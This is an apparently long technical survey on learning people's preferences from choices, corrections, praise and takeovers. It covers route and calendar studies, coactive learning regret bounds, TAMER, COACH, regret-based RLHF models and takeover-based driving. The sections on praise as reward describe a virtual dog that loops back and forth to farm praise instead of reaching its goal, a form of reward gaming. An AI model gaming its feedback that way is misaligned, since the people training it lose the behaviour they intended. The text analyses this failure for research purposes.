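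Many of the exchange rates were negative. For one person, the learned weights implausibly favored a route with an extra turn only if it was also more than 1,027 feet longer. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to the choice of routes. Each route was the best of the four on some measure, so the data contained trade-offs but no examples from which the program could learn that a shorter route is better when all else is equal.

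Negative weights also break the planner. In *Personalized Driving Route Recommendations*, the first report of the study, Rogers and Langley explain that a road with a negative cost sends the planner into an infinite loop, since every trip around the block lowers the route's total cost. They suggest giving the learner background knowledge, such as a preference for any route that is better on every attribute. The large-margin program has this preference built in because it never allows a weight below zero.

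Rogers and Langley also report that the weights failed to reproduce even the rankings they were trained on, and conclude that no linear model fits all of those rankings. People may be inconsistent, or they may care about something the map leaves out, such as a particular junction they hate. The study couldn't separate these explanations because no trip came up twice. The researchers planned to add repeats, which would show whether a driver ranks the same four routes consistently on different days. If his rankings are stable and still fit no set of weights, the model is probably missing a feature.

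Rogers and colleagues were considering multi-layer neural networks as a more flexible alternative to the weighted sum. But a network usually has many more parameters to fit, and even 120 comparisons take a while to collect in ordinary use. A driver who chooses between two routes on each trip would need 120 trips to produce that many. The planner also restricts the choice of model, because it builds a route one road at a time and so needs a cost for partial routes as well as complete ones. A weighted sum provides this automatically.

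Oh and Smith use a general classifier for calendars, which are less restrictive. It predicts which of two scheduling options the user would prefer, without scoring each one first. Training it requires alternatives to the user's choice, but she may not have seen any on screen, so the program generates them. If she moves one meeting to make room for another, the program lists every other meeting she could have moved and treats each as more important to her than the one she moved. Unlike a value function, this kind of classifier can make inconsistent predictions, such as that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

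For simple preferences, such as the time of day, Oh and Smith count weighted votes. Each time the user proposes a slot for a meeting, that slot gets a vote equal to the share of her calendar that is still free. A proposal made when the calendar is 80% full counts for only 0.2, because her favourite slots may already be taken. Slots she refuses while they are free lose votes. In a simulated four-person office, calendars built from the learned preferences scored within 0.04 of those built from the true preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated users negotiated exactly as the learner assumed, so preferences would probably be harder to learn from real calendars.

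### Coactive learning

All of these methods treat the rejected option as worse than the chosen one, but none requires the chosen one to be the best available. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) formalizes this idea as *coactive learning*. The agent proposes the option with the highest value under its current weights, and the user responds with a better one if he can. The agent then adds the features of the user's option to its weights and subtracts those of its own proposal. This is the differential perceptron, except that the sign is reversed because the weights measure value instead of cost, and the weights are updated after every correction.

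The measure of success is *regret*, the value to the user of the best option minus the value of the one the agent proposed. The agent never observes it. To bound it, Shivaswamy and Joachims need some measure of how helpful the user's corrections are. They suppose that in every round

value of correction − value of proposal ≥ α × (value of best option − value of proposal) − ξ

Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, each correction makes up at least half of the shortfall. The slack ξ absorbs any correction that does less than this or makes things worse. After T rounds,

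average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ ÷ (α√T) + (sum of the slacks) ÷ (αT)

where w* is the user's true weight vector, ‖w*‖ is its length, and R is the greatest length an option's feature vector can have. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, α is 0.5 and there are no slacks, average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000.

The proof is short:

  1. The agent proposed the option with the highest value under its current weights, so those weights give the correction no higher value. The difference that the agent adds therefore never points in the direction of its existing weights.
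  2. The difference has length at most 2R. The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.
  3. Multiplying the agent's final weights by the user's true weights, feature by feature, and adding up gives the total improvement that all the corrections made.
  4. This sum cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖. Each correction makes up at least a fraction α of the regret in its round, apart from slack, so dividing by αT gives the bound.

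The theorem requires the user's values to be a fixed weighted sum of features that the agent can compute, and the agent must always propose the option it currently rates highest. The agent does not need to know α. If the corrections are good only on average, the bound applies to expected regret. If the agent collects its updates and applies them together every k rounds, the first term of the bound grows by a factor of √k.

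The bound is of little use when a user stops correcting. If he accepts a poor proposal without comment, the correction is the same as the proposal, and the slack has to cover the whole required improvement. If he does this every time, the slack term equals the average regret, so the theorem bounds the average regret only by itself plus another term.

Real users seem able to supply corrections of the required kind without trying to. Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed a study in which 16 undergraduates each answered ten questions using Google. For each question, they built a "corrected" ranking by moving every result the student had clicked to the top of the first list of results. Five judges separately rated the results for relevance. By their ratings, the corrected ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and in most of the remaining cases the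 two rankings were identical. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten in reverse order. However, the judges rated relevance to the question, which may differ from what an individual student wanted.

The learning experiments used recorded ratings to simulate users. In one, an agent recommended films to simulated users from the MovieLens dataset, and each user responded with a film he valued more. Regret fell substantially within tens of recommendations. In a web-search experiment, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 increased regret by far less than the factor of ten the bound allows, because many corrections were better than α required. With noisy ratings, regret levelled off above zero. The simple perceptron still beat a ranking support vector machine, and it ran in about 30 minutes while the support vector machine took 20 hours. Because the support vector machine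 was so slow, the researchers retrained it only when its data had grown by 10%, so it often used old weights.

Small improvements are enough in other settings too. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) uses the same update to learn how people want a robot arm to move, from corrections that improve a trajectory without making it ideal. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) studied problems so hard that even an expert can only make local improvements. They tried more elaborate updates, including ones that adjust the step to the size of the mistake, but none did significantly better than the perceptron. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, by Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, applies the idea to the edits people make to a language model's text.

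### A limit on total regret

Under the coactive bound, average regret shrinks, but total regret can keep growing in proportion to √T. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no algorithm can do better in general. Their worst case introduces a new feature in every round, so nothing the agent learns in one round helps it in the next. Learning a driver's preferences over four fixed features is much easier.

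Mathematicians study the fixed-feature case as *online inverse linear optimization*, which advanced quickly in 2026. In each round, the learner proposes an option and then sees which one the user chose from the same set. Its regret for the round is the difference in value between the two. In the usual formulation, the weight vector and every option's feature vector have length at most 1, so the regret in a round is at most 2. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm whose total regret stays below about 21d, where d is the number of features, however many rounds there are. Cogentic, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result from a single prompt.

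The algorithm fixes a weakness of the perceptron, which takes equally bold steps in directions it knows well and in ones it has never explored. Cai and colleagues keep a matrix H, which starts as the identity matrix and records how much the learner already knows in each direction. Let v be the features of the user's choice minus those of the proposal, rescaled to length 1. The update is then

H ← H + (τ ÷ s) × vvᵀ

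weights ← weights + a × H⁻¹v

where τ and a are fixed constants and s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), calculated before H changes. Each correction makes H larger along v, so later steps in that direction are shorter. Steps in unexplored directions stay long.

Any learner will lose some value while finding out what the user wants. Suppose each of the first d rounds offers a choice between more and less of a new feature, and the user is equally likely to want either. The learner guesses wrong half the time on average. If the features all matter equally, each wrong guess loses 2/√d, so the expected total loss is √d. Sakaue (2026) showed in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that a learner can match this up to a constant factor. The constant was 2²¹, or about two million, so the guarantee is uninformative for at least the first million rounds, and the algorithm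 was not proven to run in a practical amount of time.

*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh et al., 2026) then brought the total below 13√d with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm is a variant of the one with the matrix H, but it undoes an earlier change to H once the weights have moved far enough from their values at the time of that change. For the Route Advisor's four features of time, distance, turns and intersections, the limit is 26, equivalent to 13 worst-case mistakes over a lifetime of driving. The corresponding coactive bound, with perfect corrections, is a total of 2√T, which is lower than 26 for the first 168 rounds and higher after round 169.

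These limits also hold for imperfect users. Gupta and colleagues assume only that the user values his choice at least as much as the proposal. They then measure regret against his choice, which may not be the best option. If every correction also closes a fraction α of the gap in value between the proposal and the best option, total regret against the best option is at most 13√d ÷ α.

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) also allows the user's choices to be worse than the proposal. If D is the total value the user loses through his own poor choices, the learner's regret against those choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4) × √D. If he errs at a steady rate, D grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but √D grows more slowly, so the learner's average regret still shrinks to zero. The learner eventually does at least about as well on average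 as the user does for himself, though the bound does not guarantee that it will do better.

### What choices leave open

An agent can learn to choose well without finding the user's true preference weights. Some aspects of those weights remain unknown no matter how many choices the agent sees.

Choices alone don't determine the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten changes no ranking, so choices can't show whether a driver hates turns or dislikes them a little, provided he dislikes everything else in proportion. The large-margin program fixes the scale by requiring a gap of 1. In the logistic model, doubling the weights and halving β gives the same probabilities, so a driver who always picks the better route may care deeply or just be careful.

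The same freedom can make a measure of progress unreliable. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) points out that one common measure of error is calculated with the learner's own weights, so shrinking those weights can make it as small as you like. The scale of the weights doesn't affect the choice of route, but it matters when the agent has to weigh the user's preferences against something outside the comparisons, such as the nuisance of asking him a question.

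Choices also don't fully determine the exchange rates. The choice of B over A shows only that a turn is worth more than 1.5 minutes. All the methods above produce rates consistent with that, but the rates differ widely.

| Method | Weight on a minute | Weight on a turn | Minutes he would drive to avoid a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, one step | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Logistic, two steps | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
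| Large margin with the 10% rule | 0.067 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Large margin | 0 | 0.5 | No limit |

The data are the same, so the differences come entirely from the methods. They can change which route is recommended when the driver faces a different trade-off. Suppose he is next offered B or a route C that takes 30 minutes and has no turns. Route C takes 7 minutes longer than B and has 2 fewer turns, so it is better only if avoiding a turn is worth more than 3.5 minutes. The perceptron and the logistic model recommend B, while both versions of the large-margin program recommend C.

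If he picks B, the exchange rate must lie between 1.5 and 3.5 minutes per turn. The large-margin program then moves to weights of 0.5 and 1.25, which put the rate at 2.5, the middle of that range. The 10% rule no longer has any effect, because time now has 29% of the weight. Background assumptions like this rule affect the weights most when data are scarce.

Each choice can rule out part of the region of possible weights in this way. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that tracks this region and uses roughly its centre as the next estimate, so that each serious mistake removes a constant fraction of its volume. But a choice shrinks the region only if different weights within it would lead to different choices. If every slower route the driver sees saves at least one turn per extra minute, he may choose the slower route for years without revealing whether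 avoiding a turn is worth 2 minutes to him or 20. The agent will still choose well for him until the roads change and the routes offer different trade-offs.

Missing features are a more serious problem. Suppose the driver picks a route with 25 minutes and 5 turns over one with 23 minutes and 4 turns because it runs along the coast. No non-negative weights on minutes and turns can explain this choice. The large-margin program adds a slack penalty for the choice and otherwise ignores it. The perceptron lowers both weights, and enough choices like this would make them negative, which could also explain the strange exchange rates in the route study.

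Rogers and Langley suggest using familiarity as a stand-in for whatever the map leaves out. People tend to drive on roads they like, so GPS records of past trips can supply an extra feature, with its own weight, for every stretch of road. If a driver cares more about time than familiarity, the system would still send him down a fast road he has never used. But the feature doesn't capture why he likes a road, so it can't help in a town he has never visited.

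Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2016), in *Coactive Critiquing*, let the user supply a missing feature. After every correction, their program checks whether any weights fit all the comparisons so far. If none do, it asks the user why he prefers his version. A traveller who has swapped Central Park for a museum might answer that he prefers indoor activities in winter. The program turns this into a new feature, gives it a weight of zero and continues learning.

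Teso and colleagues also worked out what missing features cost. In each round, let η be the part of the user's improvement that comes from features the program lacks. The coactive bound then becomes

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ ÷ (α√T) + (sum of the slacks and the η's) ÷ (αT)

The first term shrinks with more rounds, but if the η's average 0.1 and α is 0.5, the second stays at 0.2 or more, however long the program runs. Asking for the feature that contributes most removes the largest part of η. The test for when to ask works perfectly if the user never makes mistakes. If the user is inconsistent, there may be no weights that fit even when the program has every feature, so the program could ask for an explanation after every correction. Teso and colleagues did not see this problem in their experiments, which used simulated users.

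## Does praise or blame report reward, long-run value or improvement?

A user who picks one route over another gives the agent two options to compare, but a user who says "good" gives it only a number, and the agent has to guess what that number measures. Praise after a lane change could mean that the last second was pleasant, that the move will help later in the trip, that it was the right move, or that the car is driving better than usual. Each interpretation calls for a different way of learning from the praise.

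| What "good" reports | What the agent does with it | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Seeks the largest total over time | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Action value | Predicts the rating of each action and takes the highest | TAMER |
| A label on the right action | Raises its estimate that the action is right | Policy shaping |
| Advantage | Makes the action more likely than it was | COACH |

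### Praise as reward

The simplest approach, which sometimes works, is to give the user's numerical feedback to a standard reinforcement learner as reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2021) describes a learner whose trainer gave it +0.5 or −0.5, with silence counting as zero. It learned useful policies when the feedback was consistent and worse ones when it wasn't.

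The trouble starts when an agent can collect the same praise repeatedly. Suppose someone is training a virtual dog to walk to a goal and gives it +2 for each step forward and −1 for each step back. The dog is now one step from the goal. Stepping onto the goal earns 2 and ends the session. Stepping back and forth instead earns

−1 + 2γ − γ² + 2γ³ − … = (2γ − 1) ÷ (1 − γ²)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this comes to 4.2, so a dog that maximises its total praise never reaches the goal. This is a *positive reward cycle*, and it arises here because the trainer praises more strongly than he scolds. If he gave −2 for a step back, the loop would lose value.

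People do seem to praise more than they blame. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed this bias and traced the cycles to it. They found that agents in tasks with a goal and an end had to discount future praise heavily. In the example, the dog finishes if γ is below about 0.82. But heavy discounting makes an agent short-sighted, which undermines the reason for adding up rewards.

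Another remedy is to continue the task after the agent reaches the goal. *Reinforcement learning when a human is the one providing the rewards* describes experiments in which agents learned successfully this way with little discounting. If the dog goes back to the start each time it reaches the goal, walking forward earns 2 per step, while the loop averages 0.5.

Treating feedback as reward also seems to misread what people intend. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* used a virtual animal-training task to test whether teachers expect the learner to maximise its rewards or to treat feedback as a comment on its action. People judged isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in the other, and both experiments supported the comment hypothesis. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not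 reinforcements*.

### Praise as a score or a label

TAMER, the framework behind the Tetris study, fits its predictions of the user's ratings by minimising

sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

over the feedback so far. It never adds ratings up, so the dog steps onto the goal because +2 beats −1. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) makes the underlying assumption explicit, which is that the person has already thought about the long term. Zhang and colleagues accordingly interpret the rating as roughly the action value under the policy the trainer has in mind. Since TAMER only compares actions within a situation, the numbers can be quite wrong as long as they rank those actions correctly.

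Policy shaping assumes less about the numbers. As Li and colleagues explain, it treats feedback as a label saying whether an action was optimal and uses it directly as advice. The algorithm Advise counts how many more times the user has called an action right than wrong. If that difference is Δ and each label is correct with probability C, then

P(action is right) = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one more "right" than "wrong" gives a probability of 80%, and three more give 98%. With C = 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability is always 50%. Advise then multiplies this probability by the one the agent assigns to the action from its own experience, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose experience alone would make the agent go left 30% of the time and right 70%. If the user has labeled going left "right" once and going right "wrong" once, the agent goes left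 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

Labels work well across users who use numbers differently, because a reserved user's "fine" counts as much as an enthusiast's "wonderful". But the agent cannot tell a small mistake from a serious one.

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a user's opinion of an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving.

### The virtual dog

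*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

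After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

The researchers scripted all three of the dog's walks, so it was not really learning. On the first two, it behaved as the instructions had described. On the third, every dog took the alright route, so the first step of that walk was the same for everyone and only the dog's history differed.

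| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback was significantly above zero after bad behaviour and significantly below zero after alright or good behaviour. The bad group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the difference between the alright and good groups could be due to chance.

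This is strong evidence against a fixed rating for each action, since the same step earned praise from one group and scolding from the others. It fits the improvement reading less well than the change of sign suggests, because an alright dog that takes its usual route has neither improved nor got worse. That dog should have received about zero, yet it received the lowest mean of the three. Participants may also have had the best route in mind, or they may have been losing patience with a dog that had ignored them for two walks. The instructions also told participants how good the dog was, whereas a user at home would have to work that out by watching.

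### Praise as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action:

advantage(situation, action) = Q(situation, action) − V(situation)

where V is the average action value under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 6 and 2, and the agent will behave equally well afterwards whichever it takes. The feedback then depends on the agent's habit:

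| Agent's usual action | V | Feedback for the best action | For the middle action | For the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | +8 | +4 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Best | 10 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

The middle action earns +4 when a poor agent takes it and −4 when a good agent does. Under TAMER's interpretation of feedback, it would always earn 6, and a policy-shaping trainer would always label it wrong.

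The formula matches some habits of animal trainers. They reward a half-right behaviour until the animal has learned it, then reward only better ones. They also praise a good behaviour less as it becomes routine. In the table, praise for the best action falls from 8 to 0 as the agent adopts it. This could be why people in the TAMER studies gave fewer ratings over time, though they may also have been tired.

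COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, puts the user's number straight into a standard rule for improving a policy:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is a step size, f is the feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent just took in situation s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the change to θ that raises this probability fastest, so praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for rare actions getting feedback less often.

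Suppose an agent chooses the best, middle and worst of the three actions with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. Its average value is 2.6, so the middle action should get feedback of 3.4. If the agent keeps one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities with the choice formula used earlier (β = 1), a single update with α = 0.1 raises the probability of the middle action to 8.8%. The probability of the best action also rises, to 6.3%, because the worst action becomes less likely.

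The policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve, if on average

f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where Q is the action value under the agent's current policy and v(s) can be anything that does not depend on the action. Advantage satisfies this, and so does action value itself. The condition is more forgiving than it looks. A trainer who adds 5 to every score in some situation still meets it, so the kind of generosity that traps a reward-maximising dog does no harm on average. A trainer with an outdated idea of the agent's usual performance also meets it, provided the error shifts his scores for all the actions equally.

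### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The policy scored each movement mainly with a weighted sum of image features, so it learned something close to a set of preference weights. The trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. Because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, the program applied each signal to the robot's movement about 0.2 seconds earlier, and less strongly to movements before that. The +4 signal also affected much earlier movements.

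The robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but it tended to forget what it had learned and failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

One test shows why. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. Suppose TAMER had predicted a rating of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, possibly below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, any positive reward strengthens the behaviour.

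The comparison favours COACH, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for. But the forgetting does not depend on a skilled trainer, since anyone who praises less warmly the second time could cause it.

### When the trainer means something else

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied what happens if the learner misinterprets the trainer's feedback. They considered three kinds of trainer: one reports the immediate reward, one reports the advantage, and one reports 1 when the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise. They compared COACH, TAMER, their own COACH variant E-COACH, and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learner that estimates action values from rewards.

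| Learner | Reward feedback | Right-or-wrong feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | Did well in a test, but without a proof |
| TAMER | Does badly | Does well if it explores enough | Had difficulty in the test |
| COACH | May settle on a poor policy | May settle on a poor policy | Converges |
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |

COACH can choose the worse action because it ignores the discount factor γ. Suppose going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. COACH acts as if γ were 1, so it always goes left. E-COACH fixes this by multiplying the feedback at step t by γ^t.

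The tests used simulated trainers on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs for each learner. The result for TAMER under advantage feedback is uncertain because, as Shah and colleagues note, MacGlashan's team had found that TAMER did well with that kind of feedback.

The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also has a practical gap. It assumes that the feedback never stops, because it compares an endless series of 1s with the same series missing some terms. If reaching the goal ends the task, looping can again be worth more than finishing. A dog one step from the goal can earn 1 by finishing, or alternate between 0 and 1 forever, which is worth γ ÷ (1 − γ²). This is more than 1 for any γ above about 0.62. Scoring wrong actions −1 instead of 0 makes this loop worth less than finishing.

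Real trainers also differ. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which some people mainly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, others mainly punished mistakes, and some hardly responded. An agent that serves many users may therefore have to work out what each user's feedback number means, or use a learner such as E-COACH that tolerates several meanings.

### Comparing stretches of behaviour

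Instead of collecting ratings, some interfaces show the user two short clips of behaviour and have the user pick the better one. This prevents a generous user from rating both clips highly, but the agent still needs a correct model of what the user is comparing, such as reward or long-run value.

The usual answer is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. The difference between the two sums goes into the logistic formula to give the probability of each choice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people compare *regret* instead, which here means how much value the agent gave up by not acting optimally. When actions have predictable results,

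regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\* is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from that point on. Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance.

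When outcomes depend on luck, the regret of each action is its negative *optimal advantage*. The optimal advantage is the action's value under an optimal policy minus the value of the best action. Regret therefore depends on the decision and not the result, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision when the ticket wins. The advantage in COACH instead compares an action with what the agent currently does. If three actions have values of 10, 6 and 2 under an optimal policy, the middle one has a regret of 4 whatever the agent currently does.

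To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants played the game themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how badly each model predicted held-out answers:

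| Model | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. This is better, but it leaves much of what people chose unexplained. A separate analysis supports the regret model's main idea by showing that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed relative to where it began.

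In practice, the regret model needed less data than the partial return model. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, it produced a near-optimal driver more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model usually still scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

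The experiment also suited the regret model because participants had learned the exact rewards and practised the task. The regret model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, so it should do worse when they cannot. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people to follow a particular model made their answers fit it better. Rewording the question also improved the fit, but the improvement was significant only in some cases. The preferences people report may therefore depend partly on how the researcher asks.

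### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Partial return has a further weakness. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes neither how their returns compare nor which clip is chosen. The comparisons therefore fit a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step equally well, even though the first makes an agent hurry to the goal and the second makes it stay away forever.

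Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked why methods based on partial return work so well if people compare regret instead. In that case, a program designed to fit a reward function learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, then maximises its sum.

If the program learns the optimal advantage exactly, treating it as reward does no harm. The best action in every situation has an optimal advantage of 0 and all the others have negative ones, so the highest possible total is 0. An agent gets that total by taking the best action every time, whatever the discount factor.

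Errors in the learned advantages can bring back the reward cycle. Suppose the true optimal advantages are 0, −4 and −8, and the program learns 0.5, −3.5 and −7.5 in every state. These values still rank the actions correctly, but if they are used as rewards, the best action earns 0.5 per step, so an undiscounted agent that can repeat such steps in a loop never finishes the task. If the errors instead make the total reward of every loop negative, the agent ends tasks that it should continue.

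This mistake changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward there, pulled the learned maximum closer to 0 and reduced the problem. If a designer is confident that users compare regret, it is simpler for the agent to take the action with the highest learned score, without adding scores up.

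Chatbot developers already did something close to this. They learned scores from comparisons of single responses, then treated each response as a separate decision, as if the rest of the conversation did not matter. This looks odd if the score is a reward, but not if it is an optimal advantage, which already accounts for the later conversation.

### The readings in 2026

Recent work treats summed reward as one model of human feedback among several. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes that the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive training is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. In the survey's classification, TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted human feedback, while policy shaping and COACH guide the agent's policy. Of these three methods, Bahrpeyma credits only COACH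 with a formal guarantee, which covers local convergence.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls partial return and regret the two mainstream models for comparisons. It uses a regret-based method that learns a policy from people's choices without first learning a reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret interpretation to language models, arguing that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine. This is hard to confirm from comparisons alone, because two answers to the same prompt have the same best alternative, so its value cancels out.

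The remaining disagreement is mostly about the standard people judge against. COACH assumes they know how the agent usually behaves, while the regret model assumes they know how an ideal agent would behave. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. It accounts for what is likely to happen after a clip, but only requires the person to understand what happens under the policy being judged, not under the best possible one. This seems more realistic for a passenger, who can usually tell what the car's current driving will lead to without knowing how a perfect driver would drive.

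## What do a takeover and the absence of one say about an action?

The limousine proposed in 2003 would have learned nothing while its passenger sat quietly, though a passenger who can grab the wheel at any moment and doesn't may also be giving some information. A *takeover* occurs when a user seizes control from an agent that is acting. Several later methods learn from takeovers and from the periods between them, assuming that a user who leaves the agent alone finds its behaviour acceptable.

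### Good enough or not

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the user has a standard for when the car's driving is "good enough". He leaves the car alone while it meets that standard, even if he would have driven differently. As soon as it falls below the standard, he takes over, steers back to an acceptable situation and hands back control.

Every step then gives the learner an inequality. Let value(s, a) be the score of action a in situation s, and let B be the lowest score the user tolerates.

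  - For an action the user left alone: value(s, a) ≥ B.
  - For an action shortly before a takeover: value(s, a) < B.
  - For the user's own action during a takeover: value(s, user's action) > value(s, any other action).

The learner adds up how much its current weights violate each inequality and looks for the weights that minimize the total. Spencer and colleagues work with costs, so their signs are reversed.

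The bad stretch has to begin before the takeover, because the user is responding to something the car has already done. In the experiments, the stretch covered the last 15 steps before the takeover. The car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually chosen the bad course about that long before the car got there. The supervisor's reaction time was much shorter than 15 steps.

In a made-up example, the only feature is the distance to a wall in metres, so value = w × distance + c, and B is 0. The user leaves the car alone at 0.8 metres and takes over after it reaches 0.5 metres. Then 0.8w + c ≥ 0 and 0.5w + c < 0, so the shortest distance he accepts is between 0.5 and 0.8 metres. The function also gives 2 metres a higher value than 1 metre, but only because it is linear, since the user accepted both distances and never ranked them.

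The car retrains on all its data after every drive. Spencer and colleagues proved that at least one of the resulting policies does nearly as well as the best fixed set of weights could have done on the same data, and that the gap shrinks to zero with more drives. This holds for the situations the car's own driving leads to, even if the user only ever presses an emergency stop.

An earlier method, HG-DAgger, learns only from what the user does while in control. It can therefore become good at recovering from a mistake that it goes on making. The researchers compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a right-hand corner without hitting anything:

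| Method | Steps driven by the user | Total steps | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | Over 1,680, still colliding | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

Learning from the stretches where the user did not take over saved the user work in simulation but not on the real car, where it improved the steering instead. HG-DAgger weaved because it had learned mostly from emergency recoveries, whereas the driving in the stretches without a takeover was mostly smooth.

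The supervisor had practised being consistent, which matters a good deal. In another test, a simulated supervisor gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and both methods stopped improving early. Strictness also mattered, since a simulated supervisor who stepped in too readily kept the car out of situations it needed to learn from, and one who rarely stepped in taught it little.

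### The takeover as a penalty

Expert Intervention Learning still trains the agent to copy what the user does after taking over. This works poorly if the user slams on the brakes just before a crash, because the car should learn not to get into that position. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require the user's own actions to be good. It gives the agent a reward of −1 on the step before a takeover and 0 on every other step, then trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

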